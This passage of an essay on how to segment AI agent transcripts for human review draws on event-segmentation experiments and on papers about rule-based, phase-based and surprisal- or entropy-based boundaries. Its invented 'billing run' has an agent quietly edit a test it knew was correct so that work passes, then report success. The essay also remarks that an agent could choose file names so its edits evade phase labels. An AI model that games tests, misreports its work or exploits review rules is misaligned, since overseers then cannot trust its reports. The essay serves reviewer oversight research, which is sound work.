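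It's hard to know what would count as such a detail in a transcript. A command is clearly an action, but the agent's note at step 52 that a test's expected value is correct could be part of the action or part of the background. Lassiter and colleagues' results would support opposite conclusions in the two cases.

People also change the size of their units without being told to. In the second 1973 experiment, viewers watched someone assemble a model of a molecule, and in one version the person did something unexpected for 30 seconds. Viewers of that version used smaller units afterwards. Reviewers may do the same after an odd step in a transcript, which is a reason to let them open a large unit and see the smaller ones inside it.

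In one of the 1977 experiments, people marked fewer units when they had the most at stake. Sixty men watched a man try to build a toy tower before a deadline, and stood to win $2, 25 cents or nothing if he succeeded. Those with $2 at stake marked about 12 units on average, against 22 and 21 for the other groups. Newtson thought that excitement might have narrowed their attention. One exploratory experiment can't establish that people use larger units when more depends on the result, but it is evidence against assuming that they use smaller ones.

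Viewers also seem to be consistent in how finely they divide what they watch. When 57 people divided eight short films into units on two occasions five weeks apart, those who used many units the first time tended to do so again, and those who used many units on one film tended to use many on the others. Two reviewers who each divide the same transcript may therefore choose units of different sizes for reasons that have little to do with the transcript.

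When people divide a task for somebody else, they may choose medium-sized units. Mura and colleagues asked 20 students to write instructions with pictures based on two videos, one of someone installing memory in a laptop and one of someone assembling a pump. Other students marked fine and coarse units in the same videos. The steps in the instructions matched boundaries the other students had marked, and there were more steps than coarse units but fewer than fine ones.

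### How much a few boundary moments convey

If boundaries mark the important moments, a reviewer might be able to look at those and skip most of the rest. Newtson tested this with eight 30-second films of activities such as repairing a motorcycle or searching a desk. Newtson took three stills at boundaries and three from between them in each film, then showed 79 students one of the two sets from each film.

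The students rated how understandable the event was on a scale from 1 to 9. Boundary stills in the right order got 7.3, and stills from between boundaries got 5.0. People who had seen the whole film rated the event 7.25, so it seemed about as understandable from three boundary stills in the right order as from the film.

The students' written descriptions were less impressive. Raters scored them from 0 to 4 by comparing them with descriptions from people who had seen the film. Descriptions based on the boundary stills averaged 2.3, and those based on the other stills averaged 1.6. A summary can apparently leave people feeling that they fully understand what happened when they have missed a good part of it. Any reviewer who reads only the opening steps of each phase runs the same risk.

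Boundary stills conveyed order better than stills from between boundaries. When Newtson showed stills in the right order, 83% of students' answers were correct for boundary stills, compared with 37% for the others. Newtson later tested whether viewers were simply comparing the stills two at a time, using other people's judgements of the separate pairs to predict how well viewers should do with all three. For boundary stills, the prediction was 0.622 or 0.521, depending on how viewers were assumed to combine the pairs, but viewers scored 0.805. For stills from between boundaries, they scored 0.446, below both predictions (0.597 and 0.568).

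So viewers learned more from seeing three boundary moments together than from seeing the separate pairs. This analysis covered only six of the films, but if the result carries over to transcripts, a reviewer would do better seeing the starts of several phases side by side than on separate screens.

### Accuracy in judging archers

The most direct test of judgement in the 1977 report used archers because Newtson could learn their actual skill from long-term shooting records kept by their physical education class. Each film showed an archer shooting five arrows, filmed from the side with the target out of view. Fifty-eight people watched eight archers, pressed a button whenever an archer completed a step in shooting an arrow, and rated each archer's skill from 1 (very skilled) to 4 (very unskilled).

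The viewers couldn't reliably tell the middle levels of skill apart, so Newtson analysed only four archers. Two could hit a standard target at sixty yards at least 75% of the time, and the other two no more than 25%. Newtson measured accuracy as the correlation between a viewer's four ratings and the archers' true levels. A perfect ranking could score 1, and ratings unrelated to skill would score 0.

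With only four archers, this measure is very sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Suppose the true levels are 1, 1, 4 and 4. A viewer who rates the archers 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets a correlation of 0.89. Swapping the middle two ratings lowers the correlation to 0.45.

The average viewer scored 0.52. Newtson then took the most accurate quarter of viewers, who averaged 0.90, and found the points where their button presses clustered. A new group saw only stills from those points, with each still staying on the screen until the next point in the film. This group averaged 0.51 without having seen the moving films of these archers.

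Stills taken at the boundaries that accurate viewers marked therefore seem to have kept most of the information that an ordinary viewer used. If the same were true of transcripts, a reviewer could skip a lot of material with little loss of accuracy. But judging from the report's statistics, only about 22 people saw these stills. With a group that small, a moderate loss of accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

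The other comparison, between 0.51 and 0.90, suggests that seeing the experts' boundaries did not give viewers the experts' skill. Newtson concluded that perceiving the right parts of a performance is necessary for judging it well but not quite sufficient. However, some of the gap is probably due to luck. Newtson chose the top quarter for their high scores on this same measure. The test had only four archers, so some people in that quarter must have been lucky. Their average would probably have fallen if they had rated four new archers.

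The case that well-placed boundaries are necessary for good judgement is weaker still. It requires evidence that people judge badly when they see the wrong moments. Newtson found that people who saw stills from inaccurate viewers' boundaries scored worse than people who saw stills from accurate viewers' boundaries. But the score combined accuracy with confidence, giving most credit for a correct rating made confidently. Newtson also points out that people can be inaccurate for many reasons, so pooling their boundaries may produce a set that none of them perceived.

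A cleaner comparison used boundaries from two groups of accurate viewers, one good at ranking the archers and the other good at estimating their average skill. People who saw stills from the first group's boundaries ranked the archers better than people who saw stills from the second group's. The groups had only about 22 and 11 members, but this is the best evidence in the report that boundary position affected accuracy. It also suggests that the best boundaries depend on the judgement to be made. For transcripts, boundaries that help someone find the step where a run went wrong might not be best for judging the run as a whole.

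Newtson also measured how much each viewer varied the size of their units, by subtracting the number they marked when told to use large units from the number they marked when told to use small ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.28 with accuracy in ranking the archers, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that varying unit size improves judgement, because people who are good at judging movement may also find it easier to divide movement finely.

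Newtson called the project's conclusions "highly speculative" and thought its methods might prove more valuable than its findings. That seems right for the archery results in particular.

### From remembering to catching a fault

Better memory would help a reviewer most if the faults were in the steps that boundaries make memorable. Going by the results of Gold and colleagues, marking the boundaries between phases in the invented billing run should make the reviewer more likely to remember the error trace at step 163. It would do little to help them remember the note at step 52 or the edit at step 166, which both come partway through a phase.

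One of Newtson's experiments suggests that people are also less likely to notice something wrong in the middle of a unit. Newtson removed short pieces from nine films, some at boundaries and some between them, and asked 21 people to press a button whenever part of the action seemed to be missing. When the missing piece lasted a third of a second, they caught an average of 5.5 out of 9 at boundaries and 2.9 between them. Longer cuts were easier to notice at boundaries, but not between them. False reports were rare, at about one per person.

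A missing third of a second is not much like an improper edit to a test. More may also have been changing on screen at the boundaries, although Newtson says the films showed almost constant movement. Gold and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Huff, Papenmeier and Zacks, which found that viewers were worse at detecting a visual target at boundaries. Still, Newtson's result is consistent with the worry that a reader would overlook the edit at step 166.

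Memory may matter less for a transcript than for these films, because a reviewer can reread earlier steps. A reviewer who knows that the agent examined the test earlier, and can find the place, doesn't need to remember the exact wording of step 52. When breaks came at boundaries, Boltz's students remembered the broad outline of what happened, in what order and why. A similar outline might be enough to prompt a reviewer to go back, though the reviewer would still need to suspect the edit.

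Good boundaries can't make up for divided attention either. In another of Newtson's experiments, some viewers had to count backwards aloud while marking units. They marked almost as many units as other viewers (an average of 42, compared with 45) but answered 56% of the questions about the films correctly, compared with 65%. A reviewer could divide a transcript normally and still take in too little of it.

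Boundaries may even make a fault harder to catch when the evidence for it is spread across units. Peterson, Rogers and Bailey (2021) describe how a boundary prompts people to bind together what they have just seen, with weaker links between one event and the next. That should help a reviewer whose evidence all lies within one unit. But in the billing run, the evidence is split between the second phase and the fourth. Marking the boundaries at steps 91 and 163 could give the reviewer a clearer memory of each phase and a weaker sense that a note in one is related to an edit in the other.

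## What happens when fixed rules set the boundaries?

A fixed rule divides a transcript without anyone deciding where an activity seems to end. The simplest rules use only a count. Others use the type of entry, whether a tool has returned its output, when the user last wrote, or what the agent was apparently trying to do. The table applies five rules to the invented billing run, in which the agent finds that a test's expected value is correct at step 52, changes that value at step 166, and reports success at step 240.

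| Rule | Number of units | Units containing steps 52, 166 and 240 |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary after every 20 steps | 12 | 3rd, 9th and 12th |
| One unit per step | 240 | 52nd, 166th and 240th |
| A boundary at the first tool output once a unit has 40 log entries | 12 | 3rd, 9th and 12th |
| One unit per user request | 1 | All in the same unit |
| One unit per phase, labelled by hand | 5 | 2nd, 4th and 5th |

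### A fixed number of steps or tokens

The first rule puts a boundary after every *n* steps, whatever the steps contain. Dividing the billing run into windows of 20 steps creates 11 internal boundaries. Two of them, after steps 40 and 200, fall at the end of a phase, but only because the example uses round numbers. The other nine interrupt a phase. If the reviewer has to give a verdict at each of these nine, the interruptions may do the kind of harm that Boltz found with badly placed commercial breaks.

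Whether two steps fall in the same window depends on how far apart they are and where the counting starts. If the steps are *d* apart and each window has *n* steps, with *n* larger than *d*, then *n* − *d* of the *n* possible starting points keep them together. The error trace at step 163 and the edit at step 166 are three steps apart, so with 20-step windows, 17 of the 20 starting points keep them together. Steps 52 and 166 are 114 steps apart, so a window would need 228 steps to have an even chance of holding both.

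Windows with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time to read. At the average of 1,750 tokens per step used earlier, 20 steps come to about 26,000 words, which take an hour and three quarters to read. A long error trace would add to that. Counting tokens instead of steps evens out the reading time, but a boundary can then fall in the middle of a trace or a command.

The amount of text also depends on the software that wrote the log. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. With the model Claude Sonnet 4, runs averaged 144,587 lines under the SWE-agent harness and 2,004 lines under the OpenHands harness. The OpenHands runs contained more distinct actions (60 on average, against 46), so most of the difference in length probably comes from the log format. Windows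 of 2,000 lines would divide the average SWE-agent run into more than 70 units and leave the average OpenHands run almost whole.

### One unit per call

At the other extreme, every call to the model or to a tool can be its own unit. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this unit a span, which consists of one call, with the earlier transcript as its input, and the resulting output. The study used runs from a customer-service benchmark and a data-science benchmark, and other models judged each span in which the agent's model acted. The billing run would have 240 such spans, one per step.

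For each span, the judge saw the transcript up to that point and the agent's latest output, but nothing later and none of its own earlier verdicts. It decided whether the output contained an error and explained why. A reviewer who approves actions during a run is in a similar position, so this rule suits that job better than it suits judging a finished run.

Small units do not necessarily reduce the amount of reading. A judge that receives the whole transcript so far at each of 240 steps reads 1 + 2 + … + 240 = 28,920 steps in total, about 120 times the length of the run. A person would read each step once and rely on memory for the earlier ones, so they would again have to remember step 52 when they reach step 166.

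Three experienced data scientists then checked the judges' flags using the complete run. Of 1,131 flags, they found 555 correct. Another 289 pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 287 (25%) should not have been raised. In one coding run, a judge had flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early. Some false alarms may come from judging a call before its consequences are visible, though weak judges could also produce them. The data scientists did not look for errors that the judges had missed, so we don't know what share of the real errors the judges caught.

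The three people agreed well on the 15 runs that they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). People can evidently judge single calls consistently when they can consult the whole run and have a judge's explanation to assess. They might agree less if they had to find the errors themselves.

### Cuts that keep an action with its result

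A step includes both an action and its observation, so a boundary between steps can't separate them. But many logs store the two as separate entries, and a rule that counts entries or tokens may put a command in one unit and its output in the next. A reviewer who sees only the first unit can't tell whether the command worked, and one who sees only the second doesn't know what produced the output.

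The CodeArts Model Team's paper *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) includes a rule that avoids most of these cuts, as part of a method called STITCH. The rule gives each log entry *s*_t a value σ(*s*_t). The value is 1 if a cut after that entry is safe, for example because a tool has just returned its output or a new user instruction has arrived. It is 0 if a cut there is unsafe, for example because a tool is still running. If *t*_(k−1) is the position of the last boundary, the next one is at:

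t_k = min(S_k ∪ {t_(k−1) + L_max})

S_k = {t > t_(k−1) : t − t_(k−1) ≥ L_min and σ(s_t) = 1}

S_k is the set of permitted cut points, which are the safe points at least L_min entries after the last boundary. The rule cuts at the first point in S_k. If the unit reaches L_max entries before such a point arrives, the rule cuts there, even if a tool is still running. The paper describes σ = 0 as a strict ban on splitting, but the formula overrides the ban at L_max. The override is necessary because the units go to a model judge that can process only a limited amount of text.

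The billing run has 480 entries, counting each action and each observation as one. With L_min at 40, the first permitted cut is at the 40th entry, the output of step 20. The next is at the output of step 40, and the pattern continues, giving the same 12 units as windows of 20 steps. When every command returns its output immediately, the rule works like a fixed window of the minimum length. It makes more difference when an agent issues several commands at once or starts a long job and does other work while it waits. If the job outlasts L_max, the rule still separates the command from its result.

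STITCH uses these pieces to choose training data. A model judge reads each piece along with a short summary carried over from the previous one, identifies its subtasks and scores them from 1 to 10. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the selected material solved 43.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 34.4% after training on runs chosen by a more standard method and 26.6% without either kind of training. But STITCH also screens out weak runs before dividing them, so the improvement could have little to do with where it divides the rest.

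### One unit per user request

Requests from the user are a more meaningful place to cut. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, divide conversations with a coding agent into segments, each of which runs from a user's message to the agent's signal that it has finished:

segment = [request, action 1, observation 1, action 2, observation 2, …, finish]

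The finish signal counts as the last action. A benchmark task normally has one request, so it forms one segment. In real use, 38,241 conversations contained 151,837 segments, about four each.

The main advantage of this rule is that a reviewer can judge every segment by asking whether the agent did what the user asked. Some segments can also be checked against a real outcome. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the code written in a segment survived into the version the project accepted, though they could do this for only 4% of segments.

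The disadvantage is that the user unintentionally decides how large the units are. In the billing run, the user makes one request and the agent works for 240 steps, so the rule returns the whole transcript as one unit. This is the only rule in the table that keeps steps 52 and 166 together, but only because it doesn't divide the run.

Wang and colleagues used the segments to train a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's work succeeded, but some segments were too long even for the critic. They averaged 38,000 tokens, but a tenth had 69,000 or more. The critic could take only 64,000, so it lost the beginning of the longest ones. Applied to the billing run, the same limit would keep roughly the last 37 steps. The critic would receive the final checks and the accurate report that all tests pass, but not the note or the edit.

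Requests are also harder to find in real logs than the definition suggests. Wang and colleagues start a new segment when the agent's set of tools changes or when the messages retained from earlier in the conversation change. The harness can change those messages by condensing them to save space, which could split a long request across two segments. Cutting at every message labeled "user" would create a different problem, because the harness writes many of those messages itself.

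### One unit per phase

A phase rule labels each step by its apparent purpose and starts a new unit whenever the label changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, wrote such a rule for agents that fix bugs. Their method, Graphectory, has three main phases: localization (finding the fault), patching and validation. Two authors and GPT-5 first labelled the available commands separately, and the authors settled the disagreements. They all noticed that the same command can serve different phases, so the rule also considers which file the agent is working on and whether it has already patched anything:

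- Editing an ordinary file is patching. Editing a test file is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
- Reading or searching files is localization, except that reading a test file after a patch is validation.
- Running a Python program or the project's tests is localization before the first patch and validation after it.

Anything else, such as submitting the finished work, gets the label "general" unless the command belongs to only one phase.

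In the billing run, this rule would label the first 90 steps as localization, because reproducing a bug counts as part of finding it. The reading and reproduction phases would merge into one long unit with step 52 in the middle. The patching phase would break into many short units, since the agent presumably reruns tests and rereads code between edits. At step 166, the agent improperly edits a test file. Because the edit follows a patch, the rule would label it as validation, and a reviewer who trusted the labels would take it for a check.

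*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses 13 labels that depend on both an action and its result. The labels distinguish passing test runs from failing ones, and clean edits from edits that cause syntax errors. These rules would label step 163 as a failed validation and step 166 as a clean patch. Two careful sets of rules therefore put the most important step of the run in different phases, and neither indicates that anything is wrong with it. Using 13 labels instead of four would also produce smaller units, because the label would change more often.

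Rules like these are consistent. Mehtiyev and Assunção report 18 failures in 9,374 runs. But the labels can still be wrong about what the agent was doing. *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes an agent repairing a browser game called Hextris. After its first edit failed, the agent added temporary diagnostics to find out why, and later removed them. If the diagnostics were in the game's own code, Graphectory's rule would label both adding and removing them as patching, although the agent was still looking for the fault.

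### Can people label phases consistently?

Human judgment can capture the purpose of a step better than a list of commands can, but people may disagree. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave every step in thousands of coding runs one of five labels: environment verification, dependency installation, inspection or debugging, patching, and verification. Each unbroken block of steps with the same label became a stage, and a run typically had between 3 and 15 stages. If an agent returned to an earlier kind of work, the new block counted as a separate stage.

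The guidelines leave room for disagreement. Running tests counts as inspection, but rerunning them to confirm a patch counts as verification. After step 163 of the billing run, the agent may be doing both. The edit at step 166 is also hard to classify, because the definition of patching covers source code, configuration files and build scripts but does not mention tests.

Researchers usually measure agreement on such labels with Cohen's kappa:

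κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 from runs that two people labelled separately. This kappa measures agreement on the step where the failure began, so it is not evidence that people agree on the stages.

The best evidence on phases comes from *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), in which three people labelled each run independently. Their labels (planning, reasoning, action, observation and verification) were more general than those in the coding schemes. Agreement was substantial (by convention, a kappa of about 0.6 to 0.8) on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, but only moderate (0.4 to 0.6) on longer runs with more code. Agreement on which step contained the critical error also fell, from 0.91 to 0.67. Phase labels therefore seem to be least reliable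 on these longer runs, which most need dividing.

Two other studies report higher agreement, but their reviewers had an easier task. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which covers agents that diagnose faults in online services, one person labeled the intent of each step with help from software. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected 1,000 of those labels. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 98% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.73. The kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, and two reviewers who accept nearly everything, as these did, will agree about 93% of the time by chance.

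*Failure as a Process* (2026) took a similar approach to 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, which would have cost too much to label entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited its evidence, and two people checked the complete transcripts and made the final decisions. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, which described where an error began, what caused it and how it developed. These labels too are therefore only indirect evidence about phases. Seeing the same draft labels may also have made the two people more likely to agree.

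People can agree on most labels and still disagree on the boundaries. Suppose two people label the billing run with the same five phases, but one of them starts each new phase a step later than the other. They agree on the labels for 236 of the 240 steps (98%) but on none of the four boundaries. A difference of one step would hardly matter to most reviewers, but a difference of ten might.

Phases can contain smaller goals, or subgoals, such as finding the function that rounds an invoice total. Human annotators have marked subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, which a later section discusses. Subgoals are harder to detect with an automatic rule than phases are, because the commands for one subgoal may look just like the commands for the next.

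### What rules are good for

Most of these methods were designed for model judges and training pipelines rather than human readers. The main exception is the viewer that Jyu and colleagues built on Graphectory. It draws a run as a diagram of distinct actions, colors each action by phase, and opens a step's full text when the reader clicks on it.

Five people tested the new viewer, with ten minutes to complete five search tasks in a set of 25 runs. With SWE-agent's ordinary command-line viewer, the group got 2 of 25 answers right. With the new viewer and a different set of runs, it got 21. Everyone used the new viewer second, after practising on the same tasks, so practice may explain part of the difference. The tasks also had little to do with phases. One was to find a run that repeated a command at least 20 times, and another was to find a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. The study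 is good evidence that a diagram helps people search, but it doesn't show that phase boundaries help them judge what an agent did.

The practical case for rules is stronger. With fixed windows, whoever assigns the work knows how many units there will be before anyone opens the transcript. Rules are also quick to apply. Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs in under four minutes. Anyone with the log can reapply the rule to check the boundaries, which would matter if an agent's developer were preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer. However, an agent could exploit a public rule, for instance by choosing file names that make an edit look like work on a test.

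A rule can also make an important step stand out without interpreting it. Besides labelling stages, Li and colleagues arranged each run as a tree, in which steps that only inspect things stay together and each step that changes something starts a new branch. In the billing run, the edit at step 166 would start its own branch instead of being grouped with the steps around it. The tree helped models considerably in finding faulty steps. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of flags that were right, rose from 29% to 48%. The tree also contained a summary of each step, so the branching may not explain all of the improvement, and Li and colleagues did not test the tree on human reviewers.

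Designers can also combine rules. The formula from STITCH works with any definition of a safe point, so a boundary could be allowed only at the end of a phase. With the five hand-labelled phases of the billing run, a minimum of 20 steps per unit and a maximum of 60, the first two boundaries correctly fall after steps 40 and 90. The patching phase is 72 steps long, so the maximum forces a cut after step 150. The phase really ends at step 162, but a boundary there would create a 12-step unit, which is below the minimum, so the last of the patching ends up in the same unit as the failed test. A maximum of 72 steps would keep every phase whole, but a reviewer would need about six hours to read the longest unit.

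## What happens when a model's surprise or uncertainty sets the boundaries?

A language model can measure how unexpected each part of a transcript is, and a program can start a new unit wherever the score is high, so nobody has to write rules about commands or phases. This method also fits the experiments with films and stories, in which people often perceived boundaries where their predictions failed or where they were unsure what would come next. How well it works for a transcript depends first on whose surprise the program measures.

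### Whose surprise?

The agent's certainty varies as it acts, and software can record the entropy of its predictions or the probability of each token it chose. A second model can instead read the finished transcript and calculate the surprisal of every token, including those in the tools' output. No log records where the human reviewer is surprised, but those points probably affect which boundaries seem natural to the reviewer.

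The three can disagree about the same step, as two steps of the invented billing run show.

| | Error trace at step 163 | Edit to the test at step 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's uncertainty | No value for the trace, which a tool wrote; may rise in the agent's next message | Low if the agent had already settled on the edit |
| Second model's surprise | High if the model expected the tests to pass | Low if agents often edit tests after a failure |
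| Reviewer's surprise | High if the reviewer trusted the patch | High if the reviewer remembers step 52 |

The model and the reviewer disagree partly because they have seen different things. An agent that has just reasoned its way to a command will write it with near certainty, while a reader who can't see the reasoning may find the command odd. The rest of the disagreement arises because a model predicts what agents usually do, while a reviewer may have in mind what agents should do, such as never altering a test to make it pass.

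The agent's uncertainty is also the hardest to recover afterwards, because someone has to save the probabilities during the run or score the text again with the same model. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running and comparing agents that records these probabilities only where the model's software makes them available. A second model, by contrast, can score any transcript at any time.

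### A threshold on surprisal

The most fully worked-out algorithm comes from Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*. Their system, EM-LLM, helps a language model use texts too long for it to take in at once. It divides the text into units, stores them, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a question. It places the boundaries in four steps:

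1. The model reads the text and records the surprisal of each token.
2. For each token, the program calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of surprisal over a window of recent tokens.
3. It marks the token as a provisional boundary if its surprisal exceeds the threshold T = μ + γσ. A larger γ gives fewer boundaries.
4. It then adjusts each boundary. It tries every position between the previous boundary and the current one, and keeps the position that produces the most coherent units.

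The last step can move a boundary earlier but never later. One of its two measures of coherence is modularity, which is high when the tokens in a unit resemble one another more than chance would predict:

modularity = (1/4m) Σ [A_ij − (k_i × k_j) / 2m] × δ_ij

A_ij is the similarity of tokens i and j, measured with the vectors the model uses to look up earlier text. k_i and k_j are each token's total similarity to all other tokens, and m is the total over the whole text. δ_ij is 1 if the two tokens are in the same unit and 0 otherwise. The other measure, conductance, is the share of similarity that crosses a boundary, so lower is better.

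Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar system that uses fixed-size units. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of question-answering, summarizing and coding tasks with long texts.

| Model | Fixed-size units | Surprisal threshold | Threshold with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
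| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 34.2 | 34.9 | 34.7 |

The surprisal threshold scored higher on average than fixed units with all five models, but by no more than 1.5 points, and the adjustment added almost nothing to these averages. Most of Mistral's gain came from one of the 15 tasks, finding the passage that matches a summary, where its score rose from 64 to 83. On a second benchmark, Llama 3 did slightly worse with the threshold than with fixed units (48.8 against 50.3). Surprisal boundaries are therefore modestly better than fixed units when a model is looking things up, but these scores don't directly measure how well a person can judge the units.

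Fountas and colleagues also compared the boundaries with those that people had marked in podcasts. Boundaries from the threshold were closer to people's than random ones were, and those of fixed-size units were further away than random ones. This is encouraging, but it is in some tension with a finding by Kumar and colleagues, who collected much of the same data. They found that people's boundaries were associated with Bayesian surprise and not with surprisal. EM-LLM uses surprisal, although its paper calls the measure "Bayesian surprise". The two studies used different models and tests. Fountas and colleagues also chose their distance measure after finding that more standard ones showed very little difference between methods, so I would not rely heavily on the podcast result.

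### Ten steps of the billing run

EM-LLM scores tokens, but a reviewer's units are made of whole steps, so each step needs a single score. Suppose a second model reads steps 159 to 168 of the billing run and has the following average surprisal, in bits, for each step.

| Step | 159 | 160 | 161 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 165 | 166 | 167 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

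The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is about 2.05. With γ = 1 and all ten steps as the window, the threshold is about 5.05. Only step 163, the error trace, exceeds it, so the program splits the steps into two units, steps 159–162 and steps 163–168.

The peak at step 163 is a good boundary because it falls exactly where the agent stops patching and starts dealing with a failed test. But someone who treats the peak as a warning will inspect step 163, find an ordinary test failure, and move on. The improper edit is at step 166, in the middle of the second unit, and its surprisal of 2 is the lowest in the table. Lowering the threshold can't single out that edit, because any threshold low enough to mark step 166 marks all ten steps.

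A boundary signal doesn't reliably detect faults. Agents often edit tests after a failure, for good reasons and bad ones, so another such edit is unsurprising. This edit is wrong because of what the agent wrote at step 52. A model given the whole transcript might find the edit more surprising, but it would have to connect the edit to a single note from 114 steps earlier.

### Cutting where the agent is unsure

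Perhaps the agent's own uncertainty would do better, since an agent about to do something doubtful might hesitate. The best-known method of this type divides written solutions to maths and programming problems, not agent transcripts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, used it to train a reward model, which scores a solution piece by piece:

1. A language model writes 30 solutions to each problem, and the program saves the probability of every token the model chose.
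2. The program sets a threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it.
3. It ends a piece at each of those tokens.
4. From each cut, the language model finishes the solution eight times. The piece scores 1 if any of the eight attempts succeeds, and 0 if none does.
5. The reward model learns to predict these scores.

The reward model can then choose among candidate tokens as the language model writes, whenever confidence drops. With the better of two reward models, this raised one language model's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 25.0% to 28.6% on the harder MATH500. A separate reward model for code raised the success rate from 26.3% to 28.0% on one set of programming problems and from 19.2% to 19.9% on another.

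It is unclear how much of this comes from the position of the cuts. In one test, the reward model scored finished solutions either at low-confidence points or at five random positions, and the program kept the highest-scoring of 64 solutions. With one version of the reward model, the chosen solution was right 90.5% of the time using low-confidence points and 90.2% using random ones. The other version did better with random positions (87.0% against 85.8%). The position hardly seemed to matter during scoring, but cutting at low-confidence points may still have helped in training, since both versions had learned from pieces cut that way.

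Cuts made at low-confidence tokens tend to fall at decisions. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the maths solutions were line breaks, the usual place to divide such text. In the code, comments made up 19% of the tokens but contained 80% of the low-confidence tokens, and most of those comments were plans for what to write next. In an agent transcript, the equivalent text is the agent's commentary and reasoning. If the log omits the reasoning, as the coding logs in *TraceLab* do, much of this signal is probably missing.

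Later work uses entropy in place of the chosen token's probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in a model's written reasoning have almost no entropy, while a fifth exceed 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy tend to link one part of the reasoning to the next, so they look like good places to cut. *Believe Your Model* (2026) cut at tokens above the same threshold and got pieces that were far too short, because the threshold allows one possible cut for every five tokens. It fixed this by setting a minimum length of 200.

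### What happens to entropy after a tool result

Unlike a model solving a maths problem, an agent keeps receiving text that it did not write. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how this text affects entropy in two kinds of agent, one with a search engine and one with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens the agent wrote after each tool call, and it rose more after search results than after Python output.

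Zhou and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In their runs on maths and science questions, entropy often fell after a tool result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Both findings may hold if entropy jumps when the agent starts to write and falls as it continues. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found this pattern in coding runs, where entropy tended to spike at the start of each action and then fall. The pattern was less distinct in runs that included long web pages, where entropy stayed high throughout.

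If entropy spikes at the start of nearly every action, splitting the transcript wherever a token's entropy exceeds a threshold will mostly reproduce the step boundaries already marked in the log. A useful signal has to compare one step with another. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) defines one that compares the average entropy of the reasoning before a tool call with that of the reasoning after the result arrives.

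Such comparisons can detect real differences between tool results. *ProCredit* (2026) studied agents operating simulated apps and sorted their tool results into errors, results that advanced the task, and ordinary results. In the smallest model before training, entropy in the first 20 tokens after an error was 0.235 nats higher than after an ordinary result in the same run. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) After training with the paper's method, entropy in tokens 21 to 60 was 0.093 nats lower after a result that advanced the task than after an ordinary one.

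In the billing run, the agent's entropy would probably rise one step late. The error trace is the observation in step 163, so the agent's first uncertain words come at the start of step 164. A cut there would leave the trace at the end of the patching unit and put the agent's response to it in the next one. Anyone who uses the agent's entropy to place cuts should move the cut back to the start of the step whose result caused the rise.

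The agent's uncertainty doesn't reliably expose faults either. Zhou and colleagues found long runs that had low average entropy but wrong answers, both when a model worked without tools and when it used the OpenCode harness. In another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong runs on a set of questions with images had higher entropy than right ones. A reviewer who read only the confident stretches, or only the uncertain ones, would therefore miss some faults. These runs answered exam-style questions, and the entropy covered only the most probable candidate tokens, so the pattern could differ in long coding runs. But there is no reason to expect an agent to be uncertain before an edit that it treats as the obvious next step.

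All of these studies measured entropy in order to train, watermark or compare agents. None gave a reviewer a transcript divided at the peaks.

### Asking a model to mark the boundaries

A simpler approach is to ask a language model where one event ends and the next begins. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to divide three spoken stories into events. In the prompt, they defined an event as an ongoing coherent situation and asked GPT-3 to copy the story exactly, starting each new event on a new line. GPT-3 could take in only a few thousand tokens at a time, so they gave it the story in excerpts. Each excerpt began at the start of the last event in the previous one, in case that event had been cut short.

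The distance between the model's boundaries and people's boundaries was the share of sentence breaks on which they disagreed. A second version of the prompt asked for "long" events.

| Story | Events, people's consensus | Events, GPT-3 (distance) | Events, GPT-3 asked for long ones (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman", second listening | 20 | 23 (0.245) | 14 (0.191) |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 88 (0.250) | 59 (0.193) |
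| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 139 (0.264) | 76 (0.168) |

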